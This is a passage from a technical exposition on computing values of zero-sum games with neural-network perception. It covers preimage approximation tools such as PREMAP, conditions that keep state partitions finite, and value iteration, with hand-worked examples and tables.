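αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines layer by layer gives a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on the label's lead over each rival. Where all the lower bounds are positive, the label certainly wins. Where any upper bound is negative, it certainly loses. The first condition defines an inner polytope, and removing the points that meet the second leaves an outer polytope.

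For example, the small classifier from the first section has an input x from 0 to 5 and units h₁ = max(0, x−1) and h₂ = max(0, x−3). Label B beats label A where the lead g = h₁ − 2h₂ − 1 is positive, which is between 2 and 4. Both units are unstable on the whole interval, and their upper bounds are h₁ ≤ 0.8x and h₂ ≤ 0.4x. Combining h₁ ≥ x − 1 with the upper bound on h₂ gives g ≥ (x − 1) − 0.8x − 1 = 0.2x − 2. This lower bound is negative on the whole interval, and no other slope for the lower bound on h₁ makes it positive anywhere, so the inner approximation is empty. For the outer approximation, the upper bound on h₁ gives g ≤ 0.8x − 1 when combined with h₂ ≥ 0, and g ≤ 5 − 1.2x when combined with h₂ ≥ x − 3. B can therefore win only between 1.25 and 4.17.

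Splitting the interval tightens these bounds, because fewer units are unstable on each part. To the left of x = 3 the second unit is off, so g = h₁ − 1 ≥ x − 2, and B certainly wins from 2 to 3. To the right both units are on and g = 4 − x exactly, which adds the stretch from 3 to 4. The table ignores endpoints, where ties go to A:

| Splits | Inner approximation | Outer approximation |
|---|---|---|
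| none | empty | 1.25 to 4.17 |
| at 2.5 | 2 to 3.33 | 1.67 to 4 |
| at 3 | 2 to 4 | 1.5 to 4 |
| at 3 and 1 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |

The split at 2.5 halves the input, while the splits at 3 and 1 are at the points where the units switch. Zhang and colleagues' tool, also named PREMAP, offers both kinds of split. In each round it selects the part with the largest estimated gap between the approximation and the true preimage, splits it, and adjusts the slopes α to make the inner polytopes larger or the outer ones smaller. The user can stop it at any time and still have a valid approximation.

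Zhang and colleagues measure the quality of an approximation by its *coverage*, which is its volume divided by the volume of the true preimage. An inner approximation has coverage of at most 1 and an outer one at least 1. They estimate the volumes by sampling, so the coverage is a statistical estimate, but they prove the containment.

| Network | Exact method | Inner approximation | Outer approximation |
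|---|---|---|---|
| parking, 2 inputs, 20 units | 13 polytopes, 3,175 s | 4 polytopes, 1.1 s, coverage 0.95 | 4 polytopes, 1.1 s, coverage 1.08 |
| aircraft advisories, 4 inputs, 21 units | 131 polytopes, 6,363 s | 15 polytopes, 10.8 s, coverage 0.91 | 1 polytope, 1.0 s, coverage 1.04 |
| pole balancing, 4 inputs, 2 layers of 64 | too large | 66 polytopes, 31 s, coverage 0.76 | 22 polytopes, 11 s, coverage 1.25 |
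| formation flight, 8 inputs, 2 layers of 256 | too large | 677 polytopes, 590 s, coverage 0.75 | 43 polytopes, 42 s, coverage 1.24 |

The first two rows are averages over labels or networks, with targets of 0.90 and 1.10. For the two larger networks, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the targets to 0.75 and 1.25 and examined only part of the input space, and the table shows the largest input regions they used. Tighter targets can require much more computation. For the formation-flight network, the number of splits rose steeply as the target approached 1. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, an alternative algorithm for outer approximations only. On the parking network, it was slightly faster and slightly tighter than PREMAP, with an average coverage of 1.06.

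*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) describes PREMAP2, a successor to PREMAP. After each split, PREMAP2 also tightens the bounds of other units, in earlier layers as well as later ones. It prioritizes splitting units whose linear bounds are loose, whereas PREMAP split units that divide the samples evenly. It draws new samples when a part contains too few.

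Björklund and colleagues compared PREMAP and PREMAP2 with a limit of ten minutes, letting both split only on units. For pole balancing, PREMAP's inner approximation reached a coverage of 0.27 within the limit, while PREMAP2 met the target of 0.75 in 21 seconds. For formation flight, PREMAP2 reached only 0.47. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, PREMAP had reached 0.75 on the same input region in about three minutes by splitting inputs. Splitting inputs, which PREMAP supports, may therefore work better for a game with only a few coordinates. PREMAP2's advantage is clearer for image-sized inputs.

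### What the gap does to a game

A state that lies in no inner polytope and in the outer polytopes of several labels has an uncertain percept. On the parking network, the inner approximations cover about 94.5% of their preimages. The four preimages are roughly equal in size, so up to about 5.5% of the square is uncertain. If two vehicles used this classifier in a game, up to about 11% of the environment states would have at least one uncertain percept, because either vehicle could be in the uncertain part of the square. The outer polytopes would determine the percepts in some of these states, but the opponent can steer towards the rest.

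Yan and colleagues' exactness result depends on using the network's true regions. If a program fills the gap with guessed labels, it solves a game with a different classifier, with no guarantee that the resulting value is close to the real one or conservative. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Björklund and colleagues address this, because they apply their polytopes to other problems, such as finding the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly.

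One can restore a guarantee by letting player 2 choose each uncertain percept from the labels that the polytopes allow. The true label is always among them, so player 2 could choose exactly as the network would. Player 1 can secure in the real game whatever it can secure against this stronger opponent, so the computed value is a lower bound. If player 1 chooses the uncertain percepts instead, the computed value is an upper bound.

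The definition of a neuro-symbolic game can express this choice. An enlarged game includes a half-step after each joint action, in which the environment stays where it is, player 1 idles, and player 2 picks the labels and stores them in its local state. The perception functions take local states as inputs, so they can return the stored label wherever the polytopes allow it and a fixed allowed label elsewhere. If only full steps earn rewards and each half of the cycle has discount factor √β, the total discounted reward stays the same. The new perception functions are piecewise constant, so the exact theory applies to the enlarged game.

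In the line example, suppose the approximations leave the percept uncertain between 0.9 and 1.1. The controller that stays on "left" and switches on "right" earns 2.176 from x = 2, with its last reward at x = 1.024. If the opponent chooses the uncertain percepts, it picks "left" at 1.024, and the controller earns 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96. If player 1 chooses them, the total stays at 2.176. These bounds enclose the true value, and splitting the region further to prove that the percept at 1.024 is "right" would make them equal for this starting point.

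## Checking that the dynamics and rewards keep the partition finite

The perception partition groups states by their current percepts, but a minimax backup also depends on where each state moves next. A program therefore has to cut the regions further, possibly again at each backup. This works only if every round of cutting leaves finitely many regions. Yan and colleagues put three conditions on the model to ensure this. Read literally, the conditions exclude some very simple motions, including the moves in their own parking example. The results still hold for ReLU networks and piecewise linear motion, because every region can then be a polytope.

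### The three conditions

A finite Borel partition divides a set of states into finitely many disjoint connected Borel sets. The conditions are:

1. For each joint action α, the environment transition δₑ(·, α) is bimeasurable and pulls finite partitions back to finite partitions. *Bimeasurable* means that the transition is Borel measurable and also sends every Borel set to a Borel set. *Pulling back* means that for every finite Borel partition Φ of the environment states there is another one, Ψ, such that all states in a region of Ψ move into the same region of Φ.
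2. For each pair of local states, each agent's percept is a piecewise constant function of the environment state.
3. The state reward is a piecewise constant function of the state, and so is the action reward for each joint action.

Yan and colleagues call a transition with the pull-back property "BFCP invertible", but it does not need to have an inverse. For example, on a connected state space, a transition that sends every state to the same point has the property, because the whole space can serve as the only region of Ψ.

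| Property | Results that rely on it |
|---|---|
| Transitions are bimeasurable | The game has a value in every state |
| Transitions pull finite partitions back to finite ones | The preimage partition exists, and a backup turns a piecewise constant value function into another one |
| Percepts are piecewise constant | The perception partition exists, as do the partitions that refine it |
| Rewards are piecewise constant | The reward partition exists, and backups keep value functions piecewise constant |

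The condition on percepts also ensures that all states in a region of the perception partition have matrix games with the same rows and columns, because the available actions depend only on local states and percepts.

### Cutting by reward and by next state

For a joint action α, the *reward partition* is the coarsest finite Borel partition in which all states in a region have the same state reward and the same action reward for α. In the parking example, it subdivides regions of the perception partition only if the rewards depend on the vehicles' true positions.

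The *preimage partition* for α refines the perception partition. All states in one of its regions move into the same regions of the perception partition, with the same probabilities. Yan and colleagues call this property reachability consistency and prove that such a partition exists.

All states in a region φ of the perception partition share the local states and percepts of both agents, written s₁ and s₂. The probability of each pair of next local states depends only on s₁, s₂ and α, so it is the same everywhere in φ. Only the next environment state e′ = δₑ(e, α) varies within φ. Each possible target region φ′ also has a single pair of local states. If that pair has probability 0, no state in φ can reach φ′ and no split is necessary. Otherwise, φ splits into the states that can reach φ′ and those that cannot. A state that can reach φ′ has exactly one successor there, because φ′ fixes the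 local states, the transition fixes e′, and the networks then fix the percepts. The probability of that successor is that of its pair of local states. Overlaying the splits for every φ′ gives the preimage partition.

The earlier parking calculation is an example of this result. Red was in cell (1, 4) and heading for the spot in cell (4, 4), blue was in cell (3, 4), and both went right. Red enters cell (2, 4) if its x-coordinate is above 0.5, and blue stays in cell (3, 4) if its x-coordinate is at most 2.5. All states in the region that meet both conditions lead to the same two regions, each with probability 0.5. If red starts at x = 0.3 instead, it stays in cell (1, 4), so the region has to be cut at x = 0.5 for red.

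Opposite moves often cut a cell along the same line. In a cell with y between 1 and 2, moving up takes a vehicle into the cell above if y is greater than 1.5, and moving down takes it into the cell below if y is at most 1.5. Left and right also share a cut, so the four moves together divide an inner cell into quarters.

In the line example, the only border between percepts is at x = 1. If the players' choices match, x becomes 0.8x, which exceeds 1 exactly when x is above 1.25. If they differ, x becomes 1.2 + 0.4x, which exceeds 1 from every starting point. The preimage partitions are:

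| | Regions |
|---|---|
| choices match | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, 1 < x ≤ 1.25, 1.25 < x ≤ 2 |
| choices differ | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, 1 < x ≤ 2 |

The first new cut is therefore at x = 1.25. The states 1.1 and 1.3 have the same percept and reward, but a match takes 1.1 to 0.88, where the reward is 0, and 1.3 to 1.04, where the reward is 1, so no single matrix game can represent both states.

Pulling back the new border adds further cuts at 0.125 and 1.5625, which is why the first condition covers every finite partition and not just the perception partition. The line example satisfies all three conditions as stated. Connected sets on a line are intervals, and both transition formulas increase with x, so the states that move into a given interval also form an interval.

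### Regions that overlap in infinitely many pieces

In two or more dimensions, connected sets can be much wilder. To combine two partitions, Yan and colleagues take all the intersections between their regions and assume that the result is again a finite Borel partition. A counterexample of the kind mentioned earlier, with a curve that keeps crossing a line, fits in the unit square. Divide the square in two ways:

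- into the points above the curve y = 1/2 + (x/4)·sin(1/x) and the remaining points, with the curve starting at height 1/2 where x = 0
- into the points above the line y = 1/2 and the remaining points

All four sets are connected Borel sets, so both divisions are finite Borel partitions with two regions each. The points above the curve but not above the line occur only where sin(1/x) is negative, such as for x between 0.159 and 0.318, between 0.080 and 0.106, and in infinitely many more bands closer to 0. These bands are disconnected from each other, and each region of a common refinement must be connected, so it could cover points from at most one band. Therefore, no finite common refinement exists.

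The same trick breaks the first condition for the parking moves. Suppose that red moves right by 0.5, and divide red's square along the curve x = 0.5 + (y/4)·sin(1/y). Red ends up to the left of the curve if its old x-coordinate was below (y/4)·sin(1/y). Since x cannot be negative, this happens only where sin(1/y) is positive, which again gives infinitely many separate bands. The move therefore doesn't pull this partition back to a finite one. Shrinking a square towards one of its corners fails in the same way. Any such motion can split a region with an infinitely oscillating boundary into infinitely many pieces if the part that connected them lies outside the motion's range.

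This does not affect the published parking computation, because all its borders are straight, but it means the general lemmas need a restriction on the shape of the regions. The simplest is to allow only polytopes, some of whose faces may belong to a neighbouring region. Partitions with M and N polytopes then have a common refinement with at most M × N polytopes, because the intersection of two polytopes is either empty or a single polytope.

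Polytopes also survive being pulled back. Suppose a region consists of the points z that satisfy w·z + c ≥ 0 for finitely many pairs (w, c), and a transition moves x to Dx + b, where D is a matrix and b is a vector. The states that move into the region satisfy

w·(Dx + b) + c ≥ 0

for the same pairs, and these inequalities are linear in x. If the transition uses different formulas on K polytopes, one applies this calculation on each of them. A partition with N regions then pulls back to at most K × N polytopes. With "polytope partition" in place of "finite Borel partition", the proofs about preimages and backups go through.

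Smooth curved borders can also keep the partition finite. A set defined by finitely many polynomial inequalities has finitely many connected pieces, and so does the intersection of two such sets. The curve above produces infinitely many pieces only because it oscillates infinitely often. However, curved borders make the computation harder, because checking whether a region is empty is no longer a linear program.

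### Motions that merge states

The bimeasurability condition fails for another kind of motion. Let x be a vehicle's position and y its speed, both between 0 and 1, and suppose that an emergency stop sets the speed to 0 without changing the position, so the transition sends (x, y) to (x, 0). The preimage of a polytope under this transition is either empty or a polytope. If the polytope meets the bottom edge of the square, it does so in an interval, and the states that move into the polytope form the vertical strip above that interval.

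However, the transition projects a set onto the bottom edge, and the projection of a Borel set need not be a Borel set. Henri Lebesgue had assumed that it always was, until Mikhail Souslin found the mistake in 1916. By the Lusin–Purves theorem (Purves, *Bimeasurable functions*, 1966), which Cantón, Granados and Pommerenke state in a paper on analytic functions, a Borel measurable map sends Borel sets to Borel sets if and only if at most countably many of its values are each taken at uncountably many points. Such a map is called bimeasurable. The transition under the emergency stop is not bimeasurable, because every point (x, 0) is the successor of a whole vertical segment and there are uncountably many such points.

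Even an infinitely differentiable function can send Borel sets to sets that are not Borel. Darst (1971) constructed one on the interval from 0 to 1 in *C^∞-functions need not be bimeasurable*. Whether a measurable map preserves Borel sets depends on how many states share a successor. Borel sets are preserved if no two states share one, a result that Cantón and colleagues credit to Lusin and Souslin. A lemma in *Compact Median Algebras are μ-Boundaries in a unique way* (2023) shows, for spaces of any dimension, that the same holds if at most countably many states share each successor.

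The parking moves pass this test. A vehicle at x = 3.2 that moves right arrives at 3.7, and a vehicle already at 3.7 stays there because moving right would take it out of the square. At most two positions of each vehicle lead to the same successor, so at most four environment states do. If the vehicle instead drove up to the wall and stopped there, then for every y-coordinate, all positions with x from 3.5 to 4 would end at x = 4, and the move would not be bimeasurable.

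Many realistic models merge states in this way. Brakes that reduce the speed v to max(0, v − c) turn every speed up to c into 0, and a speed limit similarly turns a range of high speeds into the maximum. In one of the earlier examples, the state stores a pedestrian's previous position, which is overwritten at each step. If the overwritten position has no influence on the motion, states that differ only in that position merge. So it matters whether the theory needs bimeasurability.

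Proving that the transition probabilities are measurable does not require bimeasurability, although Yan and colleagues say in an earlier version of their paper that they use the condition for this. In their proof, they take a region φ of the preimage partition and the function q that sends each state in φ to its successor in a target region φ′. They need to show that the states in φ whose successor lies in a given Borel set B form a Borel set. They take the image q(φ), which is Borel because q is bimeasurable, and then find the states that q sends into the intersection of q(φ) and B. But every state in φ has its successor in q(φ), so intersecting with q(φ) excludes nothing. The set they need is therefore the preimage of B under q, which is Borel because q is measurable.

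The probability of moving from a state s in φ into B is then a finite sum with one term for each target region φ′. Each term is the probability of reaching φ′ if the successor of s there lies in B, and 0 otherwise. These terms are measurable functions of s, so their sum is too. The rest of the existence proof uses this fact, the bounded rewards and the Borel structure of the states and actions, and it never takes images of sets. The journal version cites the preimage lemma as the place where Yan and colleagues use bimeasurability, but that lemma only shows that q is bimeasurable if δₑ is. Ordinary Borel measurability of the transitions is therefore enough for the value to exist.

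A program should also avoid computing images because the formula that Yan and colleagues give for the image of a polytope under Dx + b uses the inverse of D, which doesn't exist for the emergency stop. Their formula for the preimage doesn't need the inverse. To check whether any state in φ can reach φ′, the program can compute the preimage of φ′, intersect it with φ, and use a linear program to test whether the intersection is empty.

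### Rewards that vary smoothly

A reward that falls gradually as two vehicles approach each other violates the third condition. The value still exists, because that requires only bounded, measurable rewards, but the finite representation fails. If the reward in the line example were x/2, the first backup from zero would give the function x/2, which takes infinitely many values and so is not constant on each of finitely many regions.

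For this reward, the exact value can be found by hand. Try V(x) = a + bx. The matrix game has one payoff for matching choices and another for differing ones, so its value is their average, and the backup gives

x/2 + 0.3 × [V(0.8x) + V(1.2 + 0.4x)] = (0.6a + 0.36b) + (0.5 + 0.36b)x.

Setting this equal to a + bx gives b = 0.78125 and a = 0.703125. The value rises from about 0.70 at x = 0 to about 2.27 at x = 2.

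The example's value function is piecewise linear only because its table is symmetric, so allowing piecewise linear value functions would not be enough in general. In an arbitrary two-by-two table where both players have to randomise, the value is a ratio involving products of the entries. Linear entries then usually produce a curved value function, and each further backup makes its formula more complicated.

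Rounding the reward to steps is simpler, and the error is easy to bound. Suppose the rounded reward differs from the true one by at most η in every state. For any pair of strategies, the two expected discounted rewards then differ by at most

η + βη + β²η + … = η/(1 − β).

Since this holds whatever the players do, the two values also differ by at most η/(1 − β). Rounding down is more useful for a guarantee because the computed value is then never too high, and it is too low by at most η/(1 − β). Rounding x/2 down to a multiple of 0.1 makes the value at most 0.25 too low.

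In the parking game, suppose the penalty grows from 0 to 1000 as the vehicles approach each other, and the modeller rounds the reward down to multiples of 50. With β = 0.6, red's true value lies between the computed value and that value plus 125. If the penalty depends on the larger of the two coordinate differences, the borders between the steps are flat and the regions split into polytopes. If it depends on straight-line distance, the borders are circular, and the modeller has to approximate them with the octagons from the crash rule or with polygons that have more sides. Finer steps reduce the error but add borders, and the program has to pull each border back through the dynamics.

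### A checklist, and the vehicle models that fail it

For a model with ReLU perception, the following conditions are enough for every partition to remain a finite set of polytopes:

- The environment states form a bounded polytope or a finite union of them, and no joint action leads outside.
- For each joint action, the environment states divide into finitely many polytopes, and on each of them the next state is Dx + b for some fixed D and b. The formula may jump at the borders, and D need not have an inverse.
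- If the environment's motion is random, it has finitely many outcomes, each following such a formula, and their probabilities are constant on each polytope. A chance of skidding that increases smoothly with speed is not allowed, and neither is continuous noise.
- The networks' inputs are piecewise linear functions of the environment state, and a fixed rule breaks ties. If the state holds x- and y-coordinates but the network takes distance and bearing, the borders between percepts are curved.
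- The rewards are constant on each of finitely many polytopes, if necessary after rounding.

Whether a vehicle model passes depends mostly on how it treats the heading:

| Model | Motion in one step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moves of fixed length, as in the parking example | adds a constant, or nothing at a wall | passes |
| Point mass with a finite list of accelerations | linear in position and speed | passes, also with speed limits |
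| Climbing or descending aircraft with a finite list of accelerations | linear in altitude and climb rate | passes |
| Car with a continuous heading θ | contains cos θ and sin θ | fails |
| Car with finitely many possible headings | linear for each heading | passes |
| Kinematic bicycle model, a standard simplified car | contains v·cos θ, and turns at a rate that depends on the speed v | fails |
| Vehicle with air resistance | contains v² | fails |

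Restricting the car to a finite list of headings works if every turn takes it from one heading on the list to another. A car that turns only by multiples of 15 degrees has 24 headings, and the environment state can store the current one as a coordinate with 24 possible values. In the bicycle model, the turn in one step is proportional to the speed, so a car that can vary its speed continuously does not stay within a finite list.

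A car with a continuous heading can sometimes pass this check after a change of coordinates. If the car only has to avoid or reach fixed objects, the modeller can store each object's position as seen from the car. Driving a fixed distance and turning by a fixed angle shifts and rotates these positions, and both operations are linear. This does not work in general with a second moving vehicle, because that vehicle's motion as seen from the first car depends on the angle between their headings.

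The three models that fail still have finite partitions if their angles and speeds are bounded. Wilkie's theorem covered sigmoid networks, and related theorems cover sine and cosine on a bounded range. But the regions have curved borders, which polytope methods cannot represent exactly. Replacing the motion with a piecewise linear approximation makes the program work again, but the result has no bound as simple as the one for rounded rewards. In the line example, changing 0.8x to 0.801x means that a match at x = 1.25 leads to 1.00125 instead of 1, which changes the percept from "left" to "right" and the next reward from 0 to 1.

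## Computing the value by value iteration

If a model passes this checklist, a program can approximate its value function by repeating the minimax backup, solving one matrix game per region each time. After any number of backups, the result is constant on each of finitely many regions. The exact value function often isn't, so the program may keep getting closer to it without reaching it.

### The minimax backup as a formula

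Let V be the current guess for the value function. For a state s and a joint action α, the entry in the matrix game is

Q(s, α, V) = r_A(s, α) + r_S(s) + β · Σ δ(s, α)(s′) · V(s′).

Here r_A is the action reward, r_S is the state reward, and δ(s, α)(s′) is the probability of moving to s′. The sum runs over the finitely many possible next states. The backup, written T, replaces V(s) with the value of this matrix game:

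[TV](s) = max over u₁ of min over u₂ of Σ u₁(a₁) · u₂(a₂) · Q(s, (a₁, a₂), V).

The maximum and minimum range over the probability distributions u₁ and u₂ on the two players' available actions in s, and the sum runs over all pairs of these actions. Value iteration starts from some V⁰, usually 0, and computes V¹ = TV⁰, V² = TV¹ and so on. One such update of all states is a *sweep*. If V⁰ is 0, then Vᵗ(s) is the value of the game that starts in s and ends after t steps.

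### Why the game has a value

The backup maps every bounded Borel measurable function to another bounded Borel measurable function. The table's rows and columns depend only on the agent states, of which there are finitely many. Its entries are measurable functions of s because the rewards and transition probabilities are measurable. The table's value is a continuous function of its entries, so it is also measurable in s.

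The backup is also a contraction with factor β, by the same argument as for finitely many states. Limits of measurable functions are measurable, so the bounded measurable functions form a complete space under the sup norm. By Banach's theorem, T has exactly one fixed point V* in this space, and value iteration converges to it from any starting function there.

To see that V* is the value of the game, let player 1 choose in each state an optimal distribution for the table with entries Q(s, α, V*). Whatever player 2 does, the expected reward at this step plus β times the expected V* of the next state is at least V*(s). The same holds at every later step, so after n steps

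expected discounted reward so far + βⁿ × expected V*(sₙ) ≥ V*(s).

Since V* is bounded, the second term tends to 0 as n grows, so player 1 secures a reward of at least V*(s). By the same argument, player 2 can keep the reward to at most V*(s). The lower and upper values therefore both equal V*(s).

This argument has one gap, which is that a table can have many optimal distributions. If the players picked among them arbitrarily at each of uncountably many states, the resulting strategy might not be measurable. Yan and colleagues close the gap by showing that their games meet the conditions of theorems in Kumar and Shiau's *Existence of Value and Randomized Strategies in Zero-Sum Discrete-Time Stochastic Dynamic Games* (1981). By these theorems, the value exists, is measurable, and is the backup's only fixed point.

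Measurability is harder to establish when the players have infinitely many actions. Nowak proves a similar theorem for that case in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Borel State Spaces*. The theorem requires player 2's available actions to form a compact set, and the rewards and transition probabilities to satisfy continuity conditions in player 2's action. The value function is then measurable only in a weaker sense than Borel. Without the continuity conditions, the usual axioms of set theory do not guarantee even this weaker measurability. Finite action sets meet all these conditions because every finite set is compact and every function on it is continuous.

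### A backup preserves finitely many regions

Proving that the value exists is not enough to compute it, because a general measurable function has no finite description. Yan and colleagues therefore prove that if V is piecewise constant, so is TV. For models that pass the checklist, where all regions are polytopes, the proof goes as follows.

1. Overlay the perception partition with the reward partitions of all joint actions. Within each region of the overlay, all states have the same available actions and, for each joint action, the same rewards.
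2. Take one of these regions, a joint action α and a pair of next local states that has positive probability under α. As with the preimage partition, this probability is the same throughout the region, and each state there has exactly one successor with those local states.
3. Pull the partition of V back through this move. It cuts the region into finitely many pieces. For all states in a piece, the successors lie in the same region of V's partition, so V takes the same value at all of them.
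4. Repeat this for every joint action and every pair of next local states, and overlay the results, which again gives finitely many polytopes.
5. In each of the final pieces, every entry Q(s, α, V) is a finite sum of constants. All states in the piece therefore have the same table, and since a table has only one value, TV is constant on the piece.

If the environment's motion has several random outcomes, the third step applies to each outcome separately.

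The theorem also gives a way to avoid the measurability gap. Player 1 has a strategy that is optimal for the tables built from Vᵗ and uses a single distribution in each region, so it is measurable. The reward it guarantees approaches V* as t grows, so the lower value is at least V*. The same argument for player 2 shows that the upper value is at most V*.

The theorem does not give the number of regions, but we can estimate it by counting the flat cuts between them. If the motion uses M different linear formulas across all joint actions, each cut pulls back to at most M cuts, one per formula. If H₀ cuts are enough to separate the percepts, the rewards and the areas where different formulas apply, then H cuts after one sweep become at most H₀ + M·H after the next. The number of cuts can therefore grow by a factor of about M per sweep, and the number of regions by a factor of about Mᵈ, where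 d is the number of continuous coordinates.

### The algorithm

Yan and colleagues' value iteration follows the proof closely:

1. Compute the overlay of the perception and reward partitions, and set V⁰ = 0 on each of its regions.
2. Pull the current partition back through all joint actions, and overlay the result with the partition from step 1. Discard the empty pieces.
3. Pick one state in each piece, compute its table, and solve the matrix game with a linear program. The solution is the new value on the whole piece.
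4. Go back to step 2, unless the largest change in the values has fallen below a chosen threshold.

Any state in a piece can be used, since all states in the piece have the same table. When the sweeps end, the linear programs also give a strategy for player 1, with one distribution over actions for each piece. The maximum error in the computed value depends on both β and the threshold.

### Four sweeps by hand

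In the line example, every table has one entry for matching choices and another for differing ones. As in the symmetric table of the first section, its value is the average of the two entries. With r(x) = 1 above x = 1 and 0 elsewhere, and with β = 0.6, the backup is

[TV](x) = r(x) + 0.3 × [V(0.8x) + V(1.2 + 0.4x)].

Starting from V⁰ = 0, the first sweep gives the reward itself, which is 0 up to x = 1 and 1 above.

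The second sweep adds only the cut at 1.25 found in the previous section. Where x is at most 1, the entries are 0 for a match and 0.6 for a mismatch, so the value is 0.3. Between 1 and 1.25, the entries are 1 and 1.6, so the value is 1.3. Above 1.25, both entries are 1.6, so the value is 1.6.

V² has jumps at 1 and 1.25, and the third sweep pulls both of them back. A match moves 1.25 to 1 and 1.5625 to 1.25. A mismatch moves 0.125 to 1.25 and never leads to 1. The cuts for V³ are therefore 0.125, 1.25 and 1.5625, together with the border between the percepts at 1. The fourth sweep adds cuts at 0.15625, 0.90625 and 1.953125:

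| Region | V¹ | V² | V³ | V⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.125 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.615 |
| 0.125 < x ≤ 0.15625 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.705 |
| 0.15625 < x ≤ 0.90625 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.732 |
| 0.90625 < x ≤ 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.759 |
| 1 < x ≤ 1.25 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.57 | 1.759 |
| 1.25 < x ≤ 1.5625 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.87 | 2.059 |
| 1.5625 < x ≤ 1.953125 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.96 | 2.149 |
| 1.953125 < x ≤ 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.96 | 2.176 |

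The number of different values grows from 2 to 3, then 5, then 8. The largest change per sweep is 1, then 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216, so it shrinks by exactly the factor β each time.

One can check the entries at x = 2 without any tables. Starting there, Player 1 always receives the first four rewards, even if all choices match, and they add up to the 2.176 calculated earlier. Player 1 misses the fifth reward only if the first four pairs of choices all match, because any mismatch keeps the position above 1 for long enough. When both players toss fair coins, four matches in a row have probability 1/16. The fifth sweep should therefore add 15/16 of 0.6⁴, or 0.1215, which agrees with its entry of 2.2975.

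Yan and colleagues' algorithm uses more regions than this calculation because it makes cuts one sweep before they are needed. V⁰ is 0 everywhere, so it has no jumps to pull back. The algorithm nevertheless stores V⁰ on the partition with a cut at 1, pulls that cut back, and computes V¹ on three regions, although two would be enough. Its first four sweeps use 3, 5, 8 and 11 regions and solve 27 matrix games, where 18 would give the same values. Storing V⁰ without any cuts would avoid the extra work.

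### Finite at every sweep, infinite in the limit

The next three sweeps in the line example need 11, 14 and 18 regions. The number grows slowly because only cuts between 1.2 and 1.6 pull back to two new cuts, while all others pull back to one. The reward and both formulas for the next state increase with x, so Vᵗ never decreases from left to right. It also jumps at every cut, so no two regions have the same value and none can be merged.

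The cutting also never ends. The first cuts are 1, then 5/4, then 25/16 and 1/8. Every cut has at least one pull-back between 0 and 2, and each pull-back has a higher power of 2 in its denominator than the cut it came from, so no chain of pull-backs returns to an earlier cut. The true value function V* jumps at all of these points, so it takes infinitely many values.

A simpler game shows how bad the growth can be. The state x lies between 0 and 1, and each player has only one action. If x is below 1/2, the next state is 2x. Otherwise it is 2x − 1, and player 1 receives a reward of 1. The discount factor is β = 1/2.

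For x below 1, the state is at least 1/2 exactly when its first binary digit after the point is 1, and each move deletes that digit and shifts the others to the left. The reward at each step is therefore the next binary digit of x. With weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, these digits sum to 2x, so V*(x) = 2x. The backup confirms this, giving ½ × 2(2x) = 2x below 1/2 and 1 + ½ × 2(2x − 1) = 2x from 1/2 upward. At x = 1 the state never changes and the total reward is 2, which also matches the formula.

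After t sweeps, Vᵗ has added up only the first t digits. It has 2ᵗ steps, each of width 1/2ᵗ:

| Sweeps | Regions | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 0.002 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 0.000002 |

The model meets every condition on the checklist, since its reward and percepts change only at 1/2 and its motion is linear on each half. The function 2x rises by 2 over the interval, so a function with N different values must be off by at least 1/N somewhere. Value iteration's error is 2/N, so a better choice of regions could at most halve it for the same N. Yan and colleagues accordingly claim only that piecewise constant functions converge to the value function, which they note need not be piecewise constant itself.

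### Earlier methods with exact regions

The idea of letting the model determine the regions predates its use with neural networks. Feng, Dearden and colleagues (2012, dating from 2004) applied it to planning for a Mars rover in *Dynamic Programming for Structured Continuous Markov Decision Problems*. A Markov decision process is a stochastic game with only one player, so the backup takes a maximum over actions instead of solving matrix games. The continuous coordinates are resources such as time and battery charge. As in the newer theory, each action has finitely many outcomes and the rewards are piecewise constant. The regions are rectangles, and the moves either shift a whole rectangle or send all of it to a single point. Feng and colleagues proved that the backup of a function that is constant on each of finitely many rectangles is another such function. They considered finitely many steps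 without discounting, so their results did not depend on behavior in the limit.

The experiments compared the method with an even grid on a rover model with 11 discrete stages. With one continuous coordinate, it was slower than the grid because managing the exact regions took more time than it saved. With two coordinates and constant rewards, it was faster. With three, the grid method did not finish within three hours at resolutions above 80 steps per coordinate. The advantage came from large plateaus in the value function. In one example with two coordinates, a few regions covered about 70% of the space, and the fine cuts were all in one corner.

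Feng and colleagues also merged neighbouring regions that had the same value, which Yan and colleagues' algorithm doesn't do. Merging can't change the values, because a backup depends only on the values of V, not on the partition used to store them. But a merged region may not be rectangular, so Feng and colleagues merged two regions only when the result fitted their data structure. They also suggested merging regions with similar values, which reduces the number of regions further but introduces an error. *Bounded Approximate Symbolic Dynamic Programming for Hybrid MDPs* (2013) develops this kind of approximation and bounds the error.

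Rectangles are too restrictive for many problems. Sanner, Delgado and de Barros (2012), in *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for Discrete and Continuous State MDPs*, give the example of a knapsack that can hold a weight of 100 and already contains a weight of k. Two more items have weights x₁ and x₂. The best result depends on whether x₁ + x₂ + k is at most 100, so the border is the slanted line x₁ + x₂ = 100 − k. Their method represents borders and functions as symbolic formulas, which can be arbitrary. They warn that the number of cases may grow exponentially with each step. To limit this growth, they store the cases in a decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no tests in which different branches can share their later parts.

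In *Closed-form Solutions to a Subclass of Continuous Stochastic Games* (2014), Kinathil, Sanner and Della Penna gave a two-player algorithm similar to the newer one. They considered zero-sum games with simultaneous choices, piecewise constant rewards and piecewise linear motion. They argued by induction that the value function of such a game stays piecewise constant for any finite number of steps. They excluded linear rewards because the linear program would then multiply player 1's probabilities by the state's coordinates. Their algorithm treats those probabilities as symbols and solves the matrix games for all states at once, whereas Yan and colleagues solve an ordinary linear program at one state per region.

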